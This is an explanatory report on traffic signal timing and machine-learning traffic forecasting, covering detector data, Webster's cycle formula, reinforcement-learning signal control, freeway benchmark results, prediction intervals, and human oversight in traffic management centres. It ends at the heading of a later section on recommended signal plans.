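# Machine learning in traffic prediction and signal control: reliability and human oversight

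## How traffic centres measure traffic and time signals

Road authorities run their busiest roads from a traffic management centre (TMC), a control room whose staff watch traffic, operate signals and electronic signs, and organise the response to crashes and breakdowns. Machine learning, which is software that learns from data or simulated practice instead of following rules written by an engineer, now does some of this work. It forecasts traffic from a few minutes to an hour ahead, suggests signal timings, and in some places sets signals or speed limits without an operator approving them first. To judge how reliable it is, readers need some knowledge of what the sensors measure, how a signal divides its time, and how well older methods already perform.

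### A shift in the control room

*Human Factors Guidelines for Transportation Management Centers* (2018), a handbook from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes how information flows through a traffic centre's control room. Operators receive roadside camera footage, sensor readings, radio calls from field crews, messages from other agencies and phone calls from the public. They respond by posting messages on electronic signs, adjusting ramp meters (signals that limit the flow of vehicles onto a motorway), switching to a new signal timing plan, updating a traveller information site or sending a patrol vehicle to a stranded driver.

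A 24-hour centre typically runs three eight-hour shifts, and FHWA advises a 30-minute overlap so that outgoing staff can brief their replacements. Duties differ by seniority. When congestion appears suddenly, a new operator tells the supervisor, an experienced operator works out a plan, and a supervisor puts the response plan into effect.

Much of a traffic centre operator's job is watching, and people's performance on continuous monitoring tasks drops noticeably after about 30 minutes. Operators also tend to anchor on the first report of an incident, so an early guess about how long a crash will block the road influences later estimates.

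### What detectors, cameras and phones report

A detector is a sensor at a fixed point, usually a wire loop in the road surface, a radar unit or a camera with image-processing software. It measures how many vehicles pass, how fast they go, and occupancy, which is the share of time a vehicle is over the detection zone. A count of ten vehicles in a minute may mean an almost empty road or a jam that barely moves, and occupancy distinguishes the two because it is high in a jam.

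Cameras show operators why traffic has stopped, but only where a camera is pointing and someone is watching. Software can work out speeds and travel times from the positions of phones and connected vehicles, even on roads without detectors. Because this data covers only some vehicles, it is fairly good for estimating speed but poor for estimating total volume.

All of these data arrive somewhat late. A detector station that reports five-minute totals can send each total only after the five minutes are over. A travel time for a ten-minute route is available only after a vehicle finishes the route, when the information about the first stretch is already ten minutes old. The travel time will not reflect any queue that has formed behind the vehicle in the meantime.

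Detectors also break. According to the 2008 edition of FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since followed by a second edition, a signal detector that fails normally places a continuous call for green, as if a vehicle were always waiting.

Even a working detector can undercount demand. The glossary of the *Signal Timing Manual* (National Academies Press) defines demand as the number of road users who want to pass in a given period, and volume as the number who do. Capacity limits volume, so when a queue does not clear during the green, a detector at the stop line counts the vehicles that cross but misses those still waiting behind them.

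To time signals, engineers also need to know how many vehicles turn left, go straight or turn right. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a guide for authorities with small budgets, calls these turning counts the most costly part of the whole process. To save money, it suggests counting for at least 15 minutes and eight signal cycles, then scaling up to an hourly rate, so a timing plan that runs for years may be based on 15 minutes of data.

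### Phases, cycles and the order they must follow

A phase is a timing unit that controls one or more movements, such as the left turn from one approach. Movements that do not cross can have green at the same time. The cycle is the time for a full round of phases. A phase's split is its share of the cycle, including the yellow and red time at its end. The offset is the delay between a common reference clock and the start of a signal's cycle, so the difference between two junctions' offsets gives the delay between their cycles.

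Suppose two signals stand 1,320 feet (about 400 metres) apart and traffic moves at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second. A group of vehicles takes 30 seconds to travel between them, so with an offset of 30 seconds the group arrives as the light turns green. With a 60-second cycle, the offset works in both directions because 30 seconds is half the cycle. FHWA calls a cycle that fits the spacing this way resonant. If the evening peak slows traffic to 20 mph, the trip takes 45 seconds and the resonant cycle becomes 90 seconds. If the signals stay on the old plan, the tail of each group meets a red light.

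Engineers fix some intervals for safety before they optimise the signal timing. Minimum green is the shortest time a phase may stay green, set so that drivers have time to react and are not surprised by an immediate change back. FHWA gives typical values of 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a limit of 40 mph or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. The yellow interval warns drivers that the signal is about to turn red. Red clearance, often called all-red, then delays the next phase while the last vehicles leave the junction.

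The usual calculation of yellow time starts from the distance a driver needs to react and stop. Yellow lasts as long as a vehicle takes to cover that distance without slowing down, so a driver too close to stop can still reach the junction before the red. Red clearance is the time a vehicle takes to travel the width of the junction plus its own length. With a one-second reaction, braking at 10 feet per second squared and a level approach at 30 mph, the stopping distance is about 141 feet and yellow is 3.2 seconds. At the same speed, red clearance for a 70-foot-wide junction and a 20-foot vehicle is 2.0 seconds. According to FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals*, a yellow that is too short leaves some drivers unable to stop safely, while one that is too long encourages others to treat it as extra green.

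A standard American signal at a four-way junction has eight phases, which Oregon DOT's *Signal Operation and Operational Approval*, a state design manual, numbers so that the main road's through movements are 2 and 6 and its left turns 1 and 5. The side street has through movements 4 and 8 and left turns 3 and 7. Engineers arrange them in two rings with a barrier across both:

| | Main road | Side street |
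|---|---|---|
| Ring 1 | 1 (left), 2 (through) | 3 (left), 4 (through) |
| Ring 2 | 5 (left), 6 (through) | 7 (left), 8 (through) |

Phases in the same ring conflict, so they must run one at a time. One phase from each ring may run together, provided both are on the same side of the barrier. This permits eight of the 28 possible pairs of phases: 1 with 5 or 6, 2 with 5 or 6, 3 with 7 or 8, and 4 with 7 or 8. If both main-road left turns are green, ring 1 can move from phase 1 to phase 2 while phase 5 continues. Both rings must finish their main-road phases and cross the barrier together before any side-street phase can start. The conflict monitor, a separate device in the signal cabinet, checks the lamps for conflicting greens.

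### Webster's formula and the cost of a wrong estimate

Every change of phase wastes a few seconds while one stream clears and the next gets moving. If two phases lose 5 seconds each, a 40-second cycle loses a quarter of every hour and a 100-second cycle a tenth. Long cycles keep people waiting at red, however, so delay is lowest somewhere in between. F. V. Webster, of Britain's Road Research Laboratory, worked out where. University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* calls his equation the most prevalent method for the problem:

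C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle length in seconds that gives the least delay, and L is the lost time per cycle. Y is the sum of the flow ratios for the critical phases. A flow ratio is demand in the busiest lane divided by saturation flow, the rate at which a queue would discharge if the light stayed green. Saturation flow is normally 1,900 vehicles per hour per lane, according to FHWA.

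At a junction with two phases, the main road's busiest lane might carry 760 vehicles an hour and the side street's 570, which gives flow ratios of 0.4 and 0.3, so Y is 0.7. If the lost time is 10 seconds, the top of the fraction is 20 and the bottom is 0.3, so C is about 67 seconds. Subtracting the lost time leaves about 57 seconds of green, which the engineer divides in the ratio 4 to 3, giving the main road about 32 seconds and the side street about 24. Both phases then run at 82 per cent of capacity. In practice the engineer would round the cycle up to 70 seconds.

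The formula does not account for pedestrians, who cross the main road during the side street's green. At 3.5 feet per second, a 60-foot crossing takes 17 seconds. The 7 seconds of walk signal before that bring the total to 24 seconds, which just fits. If the main road were 80 feet wide, pedestrians would need 30 seconds, and the side street would need a longer green no matter how few cars were on it.

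The formula behaves very differently as Y approaches 1. With lost time still at 10 seconds:

| Y | Cycle (s) | Added cycle if Y rises by 0.01 (s) | Rise in demand that uses up all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 67 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 5.3 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 22 | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 100 | 2.6% |

The last column assumes that demand grows in the same proportion on both roads and that the plan does not change. When Y is estimated at 0.7, green fills 85 per cent of the cycle. If demand is 10 per cent above the estimate, the true Y is 0.77, which the plan can still serve. When Y is estimated at 0.9, green fills 95 per cent of the cycle, and the same 10 per cent error raises the true Y to 0.99. That is more than the plan can serve, so the queue grows with every cycle until demand falls.

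Errors near capacity also tend to be in the harmful direction, because a detector at the stop line undercounts demand when vehicles are still queuing at the end of the green. A good forecast would be most useful near capacity, but the data behind it are weakest there. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* recommends reviewing timings every three to five years and whenever demand rises by 5 to 10 per cent, with smaller changes becoming critical at junctions close to capacity. The table shows why small changes matter more at these junctions.

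Engineers should not run a 400-second cycle just because Webster's formula produced one. FHWA warns against using the formula where demand approaches capacity, and adds that Webster assumed random arrivals and fixed-time signals, two conditions that American junctions rarely meet. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* (2016) proposes an alternative designed to also cover near-saturated junctions and mild forms of bus priority. Compared with Webster's formula, the alternative reduced average delay per person by 6 per cent at two-phase junctions and 22 per cent at four-phase ones. FHWA research on congested junctions also found that long cycles may be no more efficient than shorter ones where long queues keep vehicles from reaching the turn lanes.

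### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time signals follow preset plans. Most have several, and a common rule of thumb is at least four: morning peak, average day, afternoon peak and evening. The method suits city-centre grids where traffic is much the same every weekday. It costs little and needs no detectors, which can fail.

The weakness of fixed signal timing is that traffic varies from one cycle to the next, even when the timing is based on exactly the right average. If vehicles arrive at random and a lane receives ten per cycle on average, about one cycle in twenty will bring sixteen or more. A queue of *n* vehicles needs 3.8 + 2.1*n* seconds to clear, according to a rule that FHWA takes from the traffic engineer B. D. Greenshields, so ten vehicles need about 25 seconds and sixteen need about 37. A fixed green of 25 seconds leaves cars waiting in the heavy cycles, and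 one of 37 seconds wastes time in most of the others.

Actuated control uses local rules to adjust signals to detected traffic. A vehicle on a detector places a call for its phase. Once the phase turns green, it runs for at least a set minimum time. It ends when the gap between arriving vehicles exceeds a set limit or, if traffic is waiting for another phase, when it reaches its maximum green. A phase that has not been called can be skipped. Semi-actuated signals have detectors only for the minor movements and stay green for the main road when there are no calls. Fully actuated signals have detectors for all movements. The maximum green also limits the effect of a detector stuck on "vehicle present". The phase then runs to its maximum every cycle, which wastes green time but does not block the other approaches indefinitely.

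Adaptive control continuously recalculates cycles, splits and offsets from measured or predicted traffic, often across a whole network. SCOOT and SCATS are widely deployed examples. An actuated signal can extend a green light for the next car, but it does not estimate how many cars will arrive in the next few minutes. Adaptive systems rely on such an estimate, so errors in it affect their signal timings.

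### Three jobs for machine learning, three roles for people

The risks of machine learning depend on which job it may take on. *Forecasting* changes nothing on the road by itself, so a bad forecast does harm only when an operator or another program uses it. *Recommending* means proposing a specific change, such as a new offset or a diversion route. *Acting* means the software's output reaches the signals or signs.

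People can be involved in three ways. In advisory operation, the system suggests a change, and people implement it themselves if they agree. In approval operation, the system makes the change only after a person accepts it. In supervised automatic operation, the system acts on its own, but a person can step in.

Which of these is feasible depends largely on how often a decision has to be made. An engineer can spend a week on a timing plan that will run for years, and an operator can spend a minute on the response to a crash that will block two lanes for an hour. Nobody can approve every phase change at several hundred junctions, and ordinary actuated signals already run unattended.

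FHWA's handbook recommends a similar division. Machines would handle routine operations, but they would alert operators to incidents and emergencies and leave the final decision to them. Operators should also be able to bypass the automation or turn it off, and its failures should be logged. The handbook warns that under high levels of automation, operators are less likely to detect incidents and more prone to error, fatigue and boredom, which is a strong argument against relying on an off switch alone. Supervising an automatic system can leave an operator with little to do except wait for a rare fault, which they may well miss.

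### Reinforcement learning and the fair comparison

Most research on machine learning for signals uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which software learns by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. At each step it receives an *observation*, takes an *action*, and gets a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a single junction. The observation is the number of vehicles in each approach lane and how long each current green has lasted. The action is a choice among the eight permitted pairs of phases, and a filter blocks any pair that the minimum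 greens, clearance times or barrier rule out at that moment. The reward is the total delay of all vehicles on the approaches, scaled and made negative so that less delay gives a higher reward.

After training, this policy produced 11 to 32 per cent less average delay, depending on the movement, than actuated control with optimised settings. The simulation used an imaginary junction with no right turns and the simulator's default driver behaviour, so the figures do not predict the reduction on a real street. The comparison was more demanding than in many RL studies, which, as Kwesiga and colleagues point out, compare their policies mainly with fixed-time signals although actuated control is the prevailing practice.

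The meaning of a percentage improvement depends on the type of control used as the baseline. A learned controller may beat a fixed-time plan simply because it has detectors, and an actuated signal gets that benefit from a few simple rules. Where an authority already runs actuated signals, only an improvement over them is a reason to buy something new. Oregon DOT, for example, has upgraded effectively all of its semi-actuated junctions to fully actuated ones. In a city-centre grid that runs fixed-time plans, fixed-time control is the right baseline.

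Tests should compare a new signal controller with a well-timed version of the old system. FHWA notes that many authorities use the same maximum green time all day, whatever the traffic, and that some of these settings make cycles too long to be efficient. If the new controller is tested against settings like those, or against a plan nobody has revised for five years, the measured improvement will include gains that ordinary retiming would also have brought.

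## Forecasting traffic on California's freeway detectors

Adaptive signals, variable speed limits and control-room operators all depend on an estimate of what traffic will do next. Researchers mostly test forecasting models on the same few public datasets, which makes their results easier to compare than most in this field. The best-known datasets come from loop detectors on California freeways, so good results on them may not carry over to city streets, where signals interrupt the flow.

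### The datasets and the standard task

| | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | LargeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Los Angeles County | San Francisco Bay Area | California |
| Detectors | 207 | 325 | 8,600 |
| Measurement | speed | speed | vehicle count |
| Period | March to June 2012 | January to June 2017 | 2017 to 2021 |
| Interval | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time steps | 34,272 | 52,116 | 525,888 |

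*Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) set the task that most later work has kept. The model receives the last hour of data, 12 readings from every detector, and forecasts the next 12. On METR-LA, the input and the forecast each contain 2,484 numbers. The window then moves forward five minutes and the model forecasts again.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) assembled *LargeST*, the largest of the three datasets, because they considered the older ones too small and too short. California's state highways have almost 19,000 loop detectors, and METR-LA covers about 1 per cent of that number. In their own tests, they used only the data from 2019 and merged readings into 15-minute totals, so 12 steps reach three hours ahead instead of the standard one. *UltraSTF* (2025) kept this set-up. Errors from these tests are not directly comparable with METR-LA results.

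### Two forecasts that need no training

The simplest forecast repeats the last reading. It works well for a few minutes, then becomes less accurate as traffic changes. Liu and colleagues measured its average error on LargeST's San Diego detectors at 34 vehicles per 15 minutes when forecasting 45 minutes ahead, and 102 at three hours ahead.

The historical average ignores current traffic and predicts the usual speed for that detector at that time of the week, so its error is the same at every forecast horizon. Li and colleagues measured its mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and actual speed, at 4.16 mph on METR-LA and 2.88 mph on PEMS-BAY.

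A learned forecaster has to predict traffic better than both the last reading and the historical average. The last reading is harder to beat over the next few minutes, but the historical average becomes competitive further ahead.

### How DCRNN uses the road network

Li and colleagues' model, DCRNN, is a graph neural network, so it takes a map of the connections between detectors as well as their readings. The map gives each ordered pair of detectors a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the driving distance from the first to the second and σ is the standard deviation of all the distances. Pairs beyond a cut-off distance get a weight of zero. Driving distance works better than straight-line distance because detectors on opposite sides of a freeway can be metres apart and still record very different speeds.

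DCRNN then spreads readings across this map, a process called diffusion. Suppose detector A reads 60 mph, detector B, half a σ downstream, reads 40 mph, and detector C, one σ downstream, reads 20 mph. The weights from A are 1 for itself, 0.78 for B and 0.37 for C. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, and the weighted average of the three speeds is 46 mph. After one step, the value at A reflects the queue ahead. A second step averages the results of the first, which brings in readings from further along the road. The same calculation with the map reversed brings in traffic from upstream.

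In symbols, X holds the readings, W the weights and Wᵀ the reversed map, while D₁ and D₂ scale the weights so that each detector's add up to 1:

output = Σₖ [ aₖ (D₁⁻¹W)ᵏ + bₖ (D₂⁻¹Wᵀ)ᵏ ] X

Here k is the number of diffusion steps, starting from zero. Training sets aₖ and bₖ, which control how much each step counts in each direction. Li and colleagues keep the directions separate because future speed depends more on downstream than upstream traffic.

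DCRNN handles time with a recurrent network, which processes the hour's readings one interval at a time, updating a running summary. Learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new reading to add. DCRNN applies diffusion inside these gates, so each detector's summary also includes information from neighbouring detectors.

After the twelfth reading, a second recurrent network, called the decoder, uses the summary to forecast traffic five minutes ahead. It then uses that forecast to produce the next, for ten minutes ahead, and repeats this up to 60 minutes, so an early error can grow. At the start of training, the decoder receives true readings instead of its own forecasts. Li and colleagues gradually replace these readings with the decoder's forecasts so that it learns to handle imperfect input.

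On METR-LA, DCRNN's mean absolute error was 2.77 mph for forecasts 15 minutes ahead, 3.15 mph at 30 minutes and 3.60 mph at 60. A recurrent network without the road map had errors of 3.44, 3.77 and 4.37 mph. DCRNN's error was 33 per cent lower than the historical average's at 15 minutes and 13 per cent lower at 60.

### Why a much simpler model came close

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Spatial-Temporal Identity* that much of the benefit of graph models comes from telling detectors apart. Two detectors can record almost the same traffic for an hour and then diverge, but a simple network that receives only that hour's readings has to give both nearly the same forecast. The same problem arises at a single detector when similar readings occur at different times of day.

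The STID model learns a list of 32 numbers as a label for each detector, each of the 288 five-minute slots in a day, and each day of the week. It attaches these labels to the past hour of readings and passes everything through a few layers of an ordinary neural network, with no map and no recurrence.

On PEMS-BAY, STID's MAE was 1.30, 1.62 and 1.89 mph for forecasts 15, 30 and 60 minutes ahead, compared with 1.31, 1.67 and 1.99 mph for DCRNN. One pass through the training data took 16 seconds for STID and 351 seconds for DCRNN.

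Later evidence also suggests that the exact map matters little. Bohra and Vijay (*ST-GFM*, 2026) deleted half the links in the road map of a trained model that also had detector labels. Its error on 60-minute forecasts rose by only 1.4 per cent on METR-LA and 3.1 per cent on PEMS-BAY. The deletions did not affect the part of the map that the model had learned from data.

STID learns each detector's label from months of readings at that detector, so a newly installed detector has no useful label until someone retrains the model. The benchmark does not measure this drawback.

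### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers split each dataset by date. On METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, they use the first 70 per cent for training, the next 10 per cent for choosing settings, and the last 20 per cent for testing. A random split would make the forecasts look far more accurate than they are. Windows that start five minutes apart share 11 of their 12 input readings, so almost every test window would have a near-copy in the training data.

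Splitting the data by date is sound, but the test is narrow. On METR-LA, it covers about 24 days in June 2012, directly after the training period and on the same detectors. A traffic centre cannot infer from a good score how the model will perform in winter or three years later.

Both datasets record missing readings as zero, and researchers exclude these zeros from training and scoring, a practice called masking. Without it, a sensible forecast of 60 mph at a failed detector would count as a 60 mph error. But masking also removes any real zeros, and it excludes a location from the score while its detector is down, which is when operators know least about traffic there.

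Researchers usually report two other measures alongside MAE. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the true value before averaging, so a 10 mph error counts for more in a jam than in free-flowing traffic.

A detector that reports speed every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and a crash that slows traffic from 60 to 15 mph for an hour affects 12 of them. If a model's forecasts are off by 30 mph during the crash and by 1.5 mph the rest of the day, its mean absolute error (MAE) is (276 × 1.5 + 12 × 30) / 288, or about 2.7 mph. This average looks good even though the model predicted 45 mph for the whole hour when traffic was moving at 15 mph and an operator needed the forecast.

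| Forecaster | Error, normal traffic | Error, crash hour | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 mph | 30 mph | 2.7 mph | 6.3 mph | 10.7% |
| B | 1.2 mph | 30 mph | 2.4 mph | 6.2 mph | 10.3% |
| C | 2.0 mph | 15 mph | 2.5 mph | 3.6 mph | 7.4% |

Forecaster B is slightly better in quiet traffic but just as wrong about the crash. Forecaster C halves the crash error but is slightly worse the rest of the time. B has the lower MAE, but C has the lower RMSE and MAPE, and most operators would probably prefer C.

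The crash barely changes the average error across a network. If it affects five of METR-LA's 207 detectors for that hour, and every other error is 1.5 mph, the network's MAE for the day rises from 1.50 to 1.53 mph.

DCRNN's published 60-minute RMSE on METR-LA is 7.59 mph, more than twice its MAE. If the errors followed a bell curve, RMSE would be about 1.25 times MAE, so a small share of very bad forecasts must account for much of the squared error. Bohra and Vijay attribute the largest errors in freeway speed data mainly to rare drops in speed caused by incidents.

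### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Bohra and Vijay collected the published scores of twelve models and added those of their own model, ST-GFM. The table gives some of these 60-minute MAEs in mph, along with Li and colleagues' historical average and Shao and colleagues' score for STID. Shao and colleagues did not test STID on METR-LA.

| Model | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.16 | 2.88 |
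| DCRNN | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.53 | 1.95 |
| STID | – | 1.89 |
| STAEformer | 3.34 | 1.88 |
| T-Graphormer | 3.19 | 1.63 |
| TITAN | 3.08 | 1.69 |
| ST-GFM | 3.10 | 1.58 |

On these figures, the best 60-minute error since DCRNN has fallen by about 14 per cent on METR-LA and about 24 per cent on PEMS-BAY. Some of that progress may not come from better models. When Bohra and Vijay retrained STAEformer and a reduced version of Graph WaveNet with their own data preparation, both beat their published scores by 3.7 to 7.7 per cent, which is as large as ST-GFM's lead over its strongest rivals.

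Shao and colleagues tested a baseline called historical inertia, which copies the past hour forward, so its 60-minute forecast is the latest reading. Its error on PEMS-BAY was 3.05 mph, but Bohra and Vijay report 2.17 mph for what should be the same forecast. Their figure may be an average over all 12 steps, which would be lower than the error at the last step. If ST-GFM's score is also an average, it should be compared with STID's 12-step average of 1.55 mph, and ST-GFM's lead over this much simpler 2022 model would disappear. However, Bohra and Vijay say that they scored every model with the same code, and the error of their retrained STAEformer is close to its published 60-minute error. Resolving the discrepancy would require a rerun.

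Other comparisons also find small gains or none. *SIMBAD* (2026), a model that searches for similar past situations, beat the best rival model by about 3 per cent on PEMS-BAY and on LargeST's San Diego detectors, but did relatively poorly on METR-LA. In Liu and colleagues' tests of forecasts three hours ahead in San Diego, Graph WaveNet had an error of 21.6 vehicles, compared with 22.6 for the newer D2STGNN. Only half of the models they selected could run on all 8,600 detectors.

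Some recent models are pretrained on large collections of time series and need no local training, so a traffic centre would only have to supply recent readings. In *GAS-PFN*, Natter, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models, giving each 90 minutes of recent data and in some cases older examples. They report the average error up to each horizon, so their scores are not directly comparable with the table above, but they can be compared with STID's 12-step average.

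TimesFM-2.5 was the best pretrained model on PEMS-BAY over the first hour, with a mean absolute error of 2.18 mph, about 40 per cent higher than STID's 1.55 mph. Chronos-2 was the best on METR-LA, but its error of 4.38 mph was slightly worse than that of the historical average in Li and colleagues' tests. A road authority with a few months of its own data would therefore do better to train a small local model. Pretrained models make more sense where there is little local data.

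### Failed detectors

Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, trained four models on complete data from two other California datasets, PEMS04 and PEMS08. They then replaced the readings of randomly chosen detectors with zeros and ran the models without retraining. To combine speed, flow and occupancy in one score, they divided each error by the standard deviation of that measurement. The results for PEMS04 were:

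| Model | No detectors lost | 10% lost | 20% lost | Loss at which error passes the usable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 1.347 | about 4% |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.466 | about 11% |
| DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.589 | about 6% |
| Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.529 | about 4% |

D2STGNN was the most accurate model with all detectors working and the least accurate once a tenth of them had failed. A model reaches its usable limit when its error is 10 per cent, a common upper bound for traffic management. Hamad and colleagues also cite a requirement that real-time traffic information systems be available at least 90 per cent of the time, which would allow up to 10 per cent of detectors to be out of service in normal operation. On PEMS04, three of the four models passed the usable limit before 10 per cent of detectors had failed. On PEMS08, the models reached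 it later, when between 9 and 16 per cent had failed.

These results probably overstate the problem for a well-run centre. Average speed in PEMS04 is 63 mph with a standard deviation of 8, so a faulty reading of zero enters the model as an extreme standstill. Software that recognised the fault could substitute the last good reading or a typical value, but Hamad and colleagues did not test how much that would help. However, the limit is lenient because it averages the tolerances for the three measurements. The speed tolerance is about seven times the occupancy tolerance, so a model can pass while its occupancy forecasts are off by well over 10 per cent.

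A traffic centre choosing a model could repeat this test with its own record of detector faults. Real faults often cluster, for example when a communications link fails, and random removal does not reproduce that. It also does not cover deliberately falsified readings.

### New detectors and new roads

Forecasting is much harder where a model has no readings. *MoGERNN* (2025) compares errors at working METR-LA detectors with errors at locations that have none. GMSDR, one of the graph models compared, had a 15-minute MAE of 3.55 mph at working detectors and 9.25 mph at unobserved locations. The second figure is more than double the error of the historical average, which needs past data from the location.

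Pretrained models become competitive once a new detector is running. Natter and colleagues trained their model, GAS-PFN, using only artificial traffic on pieces of real road networks. They compared it with SCPT, which trains on some roads in a network and forecasts traffic on the rest. When SCPT trained on 10 per cent of the roads, GAS-PFN's mean squared error was 35 per cent lower on average across six datasets. The advantage fell to 11 per cent when SCPT trained on 30 per cent of the roads.

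### Incidents and later years

The standard datasets contain detector readings but no record of crashes, so researchers cannot easily score forecasts made during incidents separately. Fan, Li and Ye (*Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting*, 2026) criticise most existing models for ignoring incidents, and released a dataset that matches incident records to traffic readings.

Saroj and Myers (2026), in *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction*, simulated incidents because real cases were scarce. Their model forecasts travel times on a simulated road network in the Nashville area, using counts from 129 signalised junctions. Its error was 9.7 per cent overall and 6.5 per cent during incidents. The lower figure may partly reflect longer journeys, since the same error in minutes is a smaller percentage of a long trip. For incidents at 30 locations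 excluded from training, the error was 13.6 per cent.

The new locations are the more realistic test, because the next serious crash may happen somewhere with no similar crash in the data. Even so, 13.6 per cent is not far above the 7.4 per cent by which travel times varied randomly between simulation runs with identical conditions. A simulator also leaves out much of what makes real incidents hard to forecast, such as late reports and drivers who change route after checking their phones.

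Ordinary demand also varies in ways that a single score does not show. ST-GFM's 60-minute error on METR-LA was 3.11 mph on the full test set and 2.58 mph at weekends. Bohra and Vijay found that speeds fluctuate most in weekday peaks, when queues form and clear within the hour, but they did not score those hours separately. Signal plans are closest to capacity during those peaks, and errors do the most harm then.

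LargeST could be used to test how models' accuracy changes over time, since it covers the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021. Liu and colleagues left those years out of their tests to keep the slower models manageable. They split the 2019 data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, so their test period runs from mid-October to the end of December. They show that peak traffic declines over those months, so the test includes a mild seasonal change, but one much smaller than the change in 2020.

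*Damba-ST* (2025) reports that almost all models trained on a single dataset did badly when forecasting traffic over a longer period, and attributes this to overfitting to past patterns. *VaryST* (2026) uses seven years of California data from a growing detector network to test for the same weakness. Tests of this kind are still much rarer than tests on the weeks right after training. Until that changes, a centre should assume a model's accuracy will decline and keep comparing its forecasts with the historical average.

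### How often a forecast range is right

A forecast of 45 mph is more useful if the operator knows whether 20 mph is also plausible. A prediction interval gives a range instead of a single number, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A 90 per cent interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Width also matters, because a range of 0 to 80 mph would almost always contain the outcome but would be too wide to be useful.

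Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control*, built such intervals for traffic entering a group of nine signalised junctions in Xuancheng, China. They used a method called conformal calibration:

1. Train a model to predict a low and a high value for each forecast.
2. Run it on days that it has not seen, and record how far each outcome lies above the high value or below the low one. Outcomes inside the range get a negative number.
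3. Find the number that 90 per cent of these results do not exceed.
4. Move both ends of every future range outward by that amount.

The method works if future errors resemble those on the calibration days. Over seven test days, the 90 per cent intervals contained 90.7 per cent of outcomes. When demand was as high as in the busiest tenth of the calibration period, they contained only 75.7 per cent.

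Part of that drop occurs because the researchers chose the busy cases by the demand that actually occurred, and unusually high outcomes are more likely to lie above any predicted range. An operator cannot sort forecasts this way in advance. But the result shows that ranges with correct overall coverage can still miss often when roads are full, just as a model with a low MAE can give a useless forecast during a crash.

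Pretrained models can also produce prediction intervals. *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (2026) found that Chronos-2's 80 per cent intervals generally had close to 80 per cent coverage, but were too narrow on Shenzhen taxi speeds and New York bike-share data, where zeros are frequent. *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series* (2026) evaluates intervals on METR-LA and three other California datasets, and accepts coverage within two percentage points of the target. An authority could apply the same standard separately to peak hours, defining them by the clock or by current traffic so that operators know in advance when it applies.

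Coverage normally refers to one forecast at a time. If twelve forecasts each had a 90 per cent interval and their errors were independent, all twelve outcomes would fall within their intervals only 28 per cent of the time. Traffic forecast errors are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but an operator planning a diversion for the next hour needs to know the coverage for the whole hour.

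### Whether better forecasts improve control

Long and colleagues then tested in simulation whether their forecasts, which had about 4 per cent lower MAE than a historical average, shortened queues. The controller simulated the next 60 seconds for each possible choice of phases and picked the one with the lowest penalty, based mainly on queues. The tests covered 7 to 8 a.m. on the seven test days, with demand reconstructed from real records.

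Total queueing was 6.1 per cent higher with the forecasts than when the same controller assumed that no more vehicles would arrive. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 12.9 per cent more queueing to 1.2 per cent less. Long and colleagues therefore conclude that they found no stable benefit, not that forecasts do harm.

Perfect knowledge of when vehicles would set out did not help either. It gave 3.4 per cent more queueing, again with an interval that includes zero, so forecast errors cannot be the whole explanation. One reason was that seven of the nine junctions had only one effective phase choice in the simulation, so the controller had nothing to decide there. Another was that the controller's internal model handled competing queues differently from the simulation used to evaluate it. The method could use information about the future in an artificial case designed to reward foresight,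 where it reduced the internal measure it minimises by 61.5 per cent.

MaxPressure, a simple rule that uses no forecast, reduced queueing by 20 per cent compared with fixed-time control. It gives green to movements with long queues behind the signal and short ones ahead of it. The controller that looked 60 seconds ahead without forecasts performed almost identically. In this case, most of the gain came from measuring existing queues.

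Long and colleagues also found an error in an earlier version of their own system. The controller was using a minute's vehicle count before that minute had ended, when a real detector could not yet have supplied it. Any study that replays recorded data can easily make this mistake, which makes a forecast look more useful than it would be on the road.

Older work on motorways suggests something similar. *Sufficient Optimality Conditions for Distributed, Non-Predictive Ramp Metering* (2016) compares ramp meters that react only to current traffic with the best possible plan based on perfect knowledge of demand. In a traffic model, the reactive meters performed as well as the best plan on some days.

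Forecasts may be more useful for decisions that take longer to have an effect, such as diverting traffic around a crash. On San Diego's I-15 corridor, the forecasts used for this purpose come from a live simulation rather than a trained network. To test whether a forecast improves signal control, an authority would need to run the same controller with and without it, because a lower MAE alone doesn't show that queues are shorter.

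## Signal plans recommended to engineers: Google's Green Light and the Michigan retiming trials

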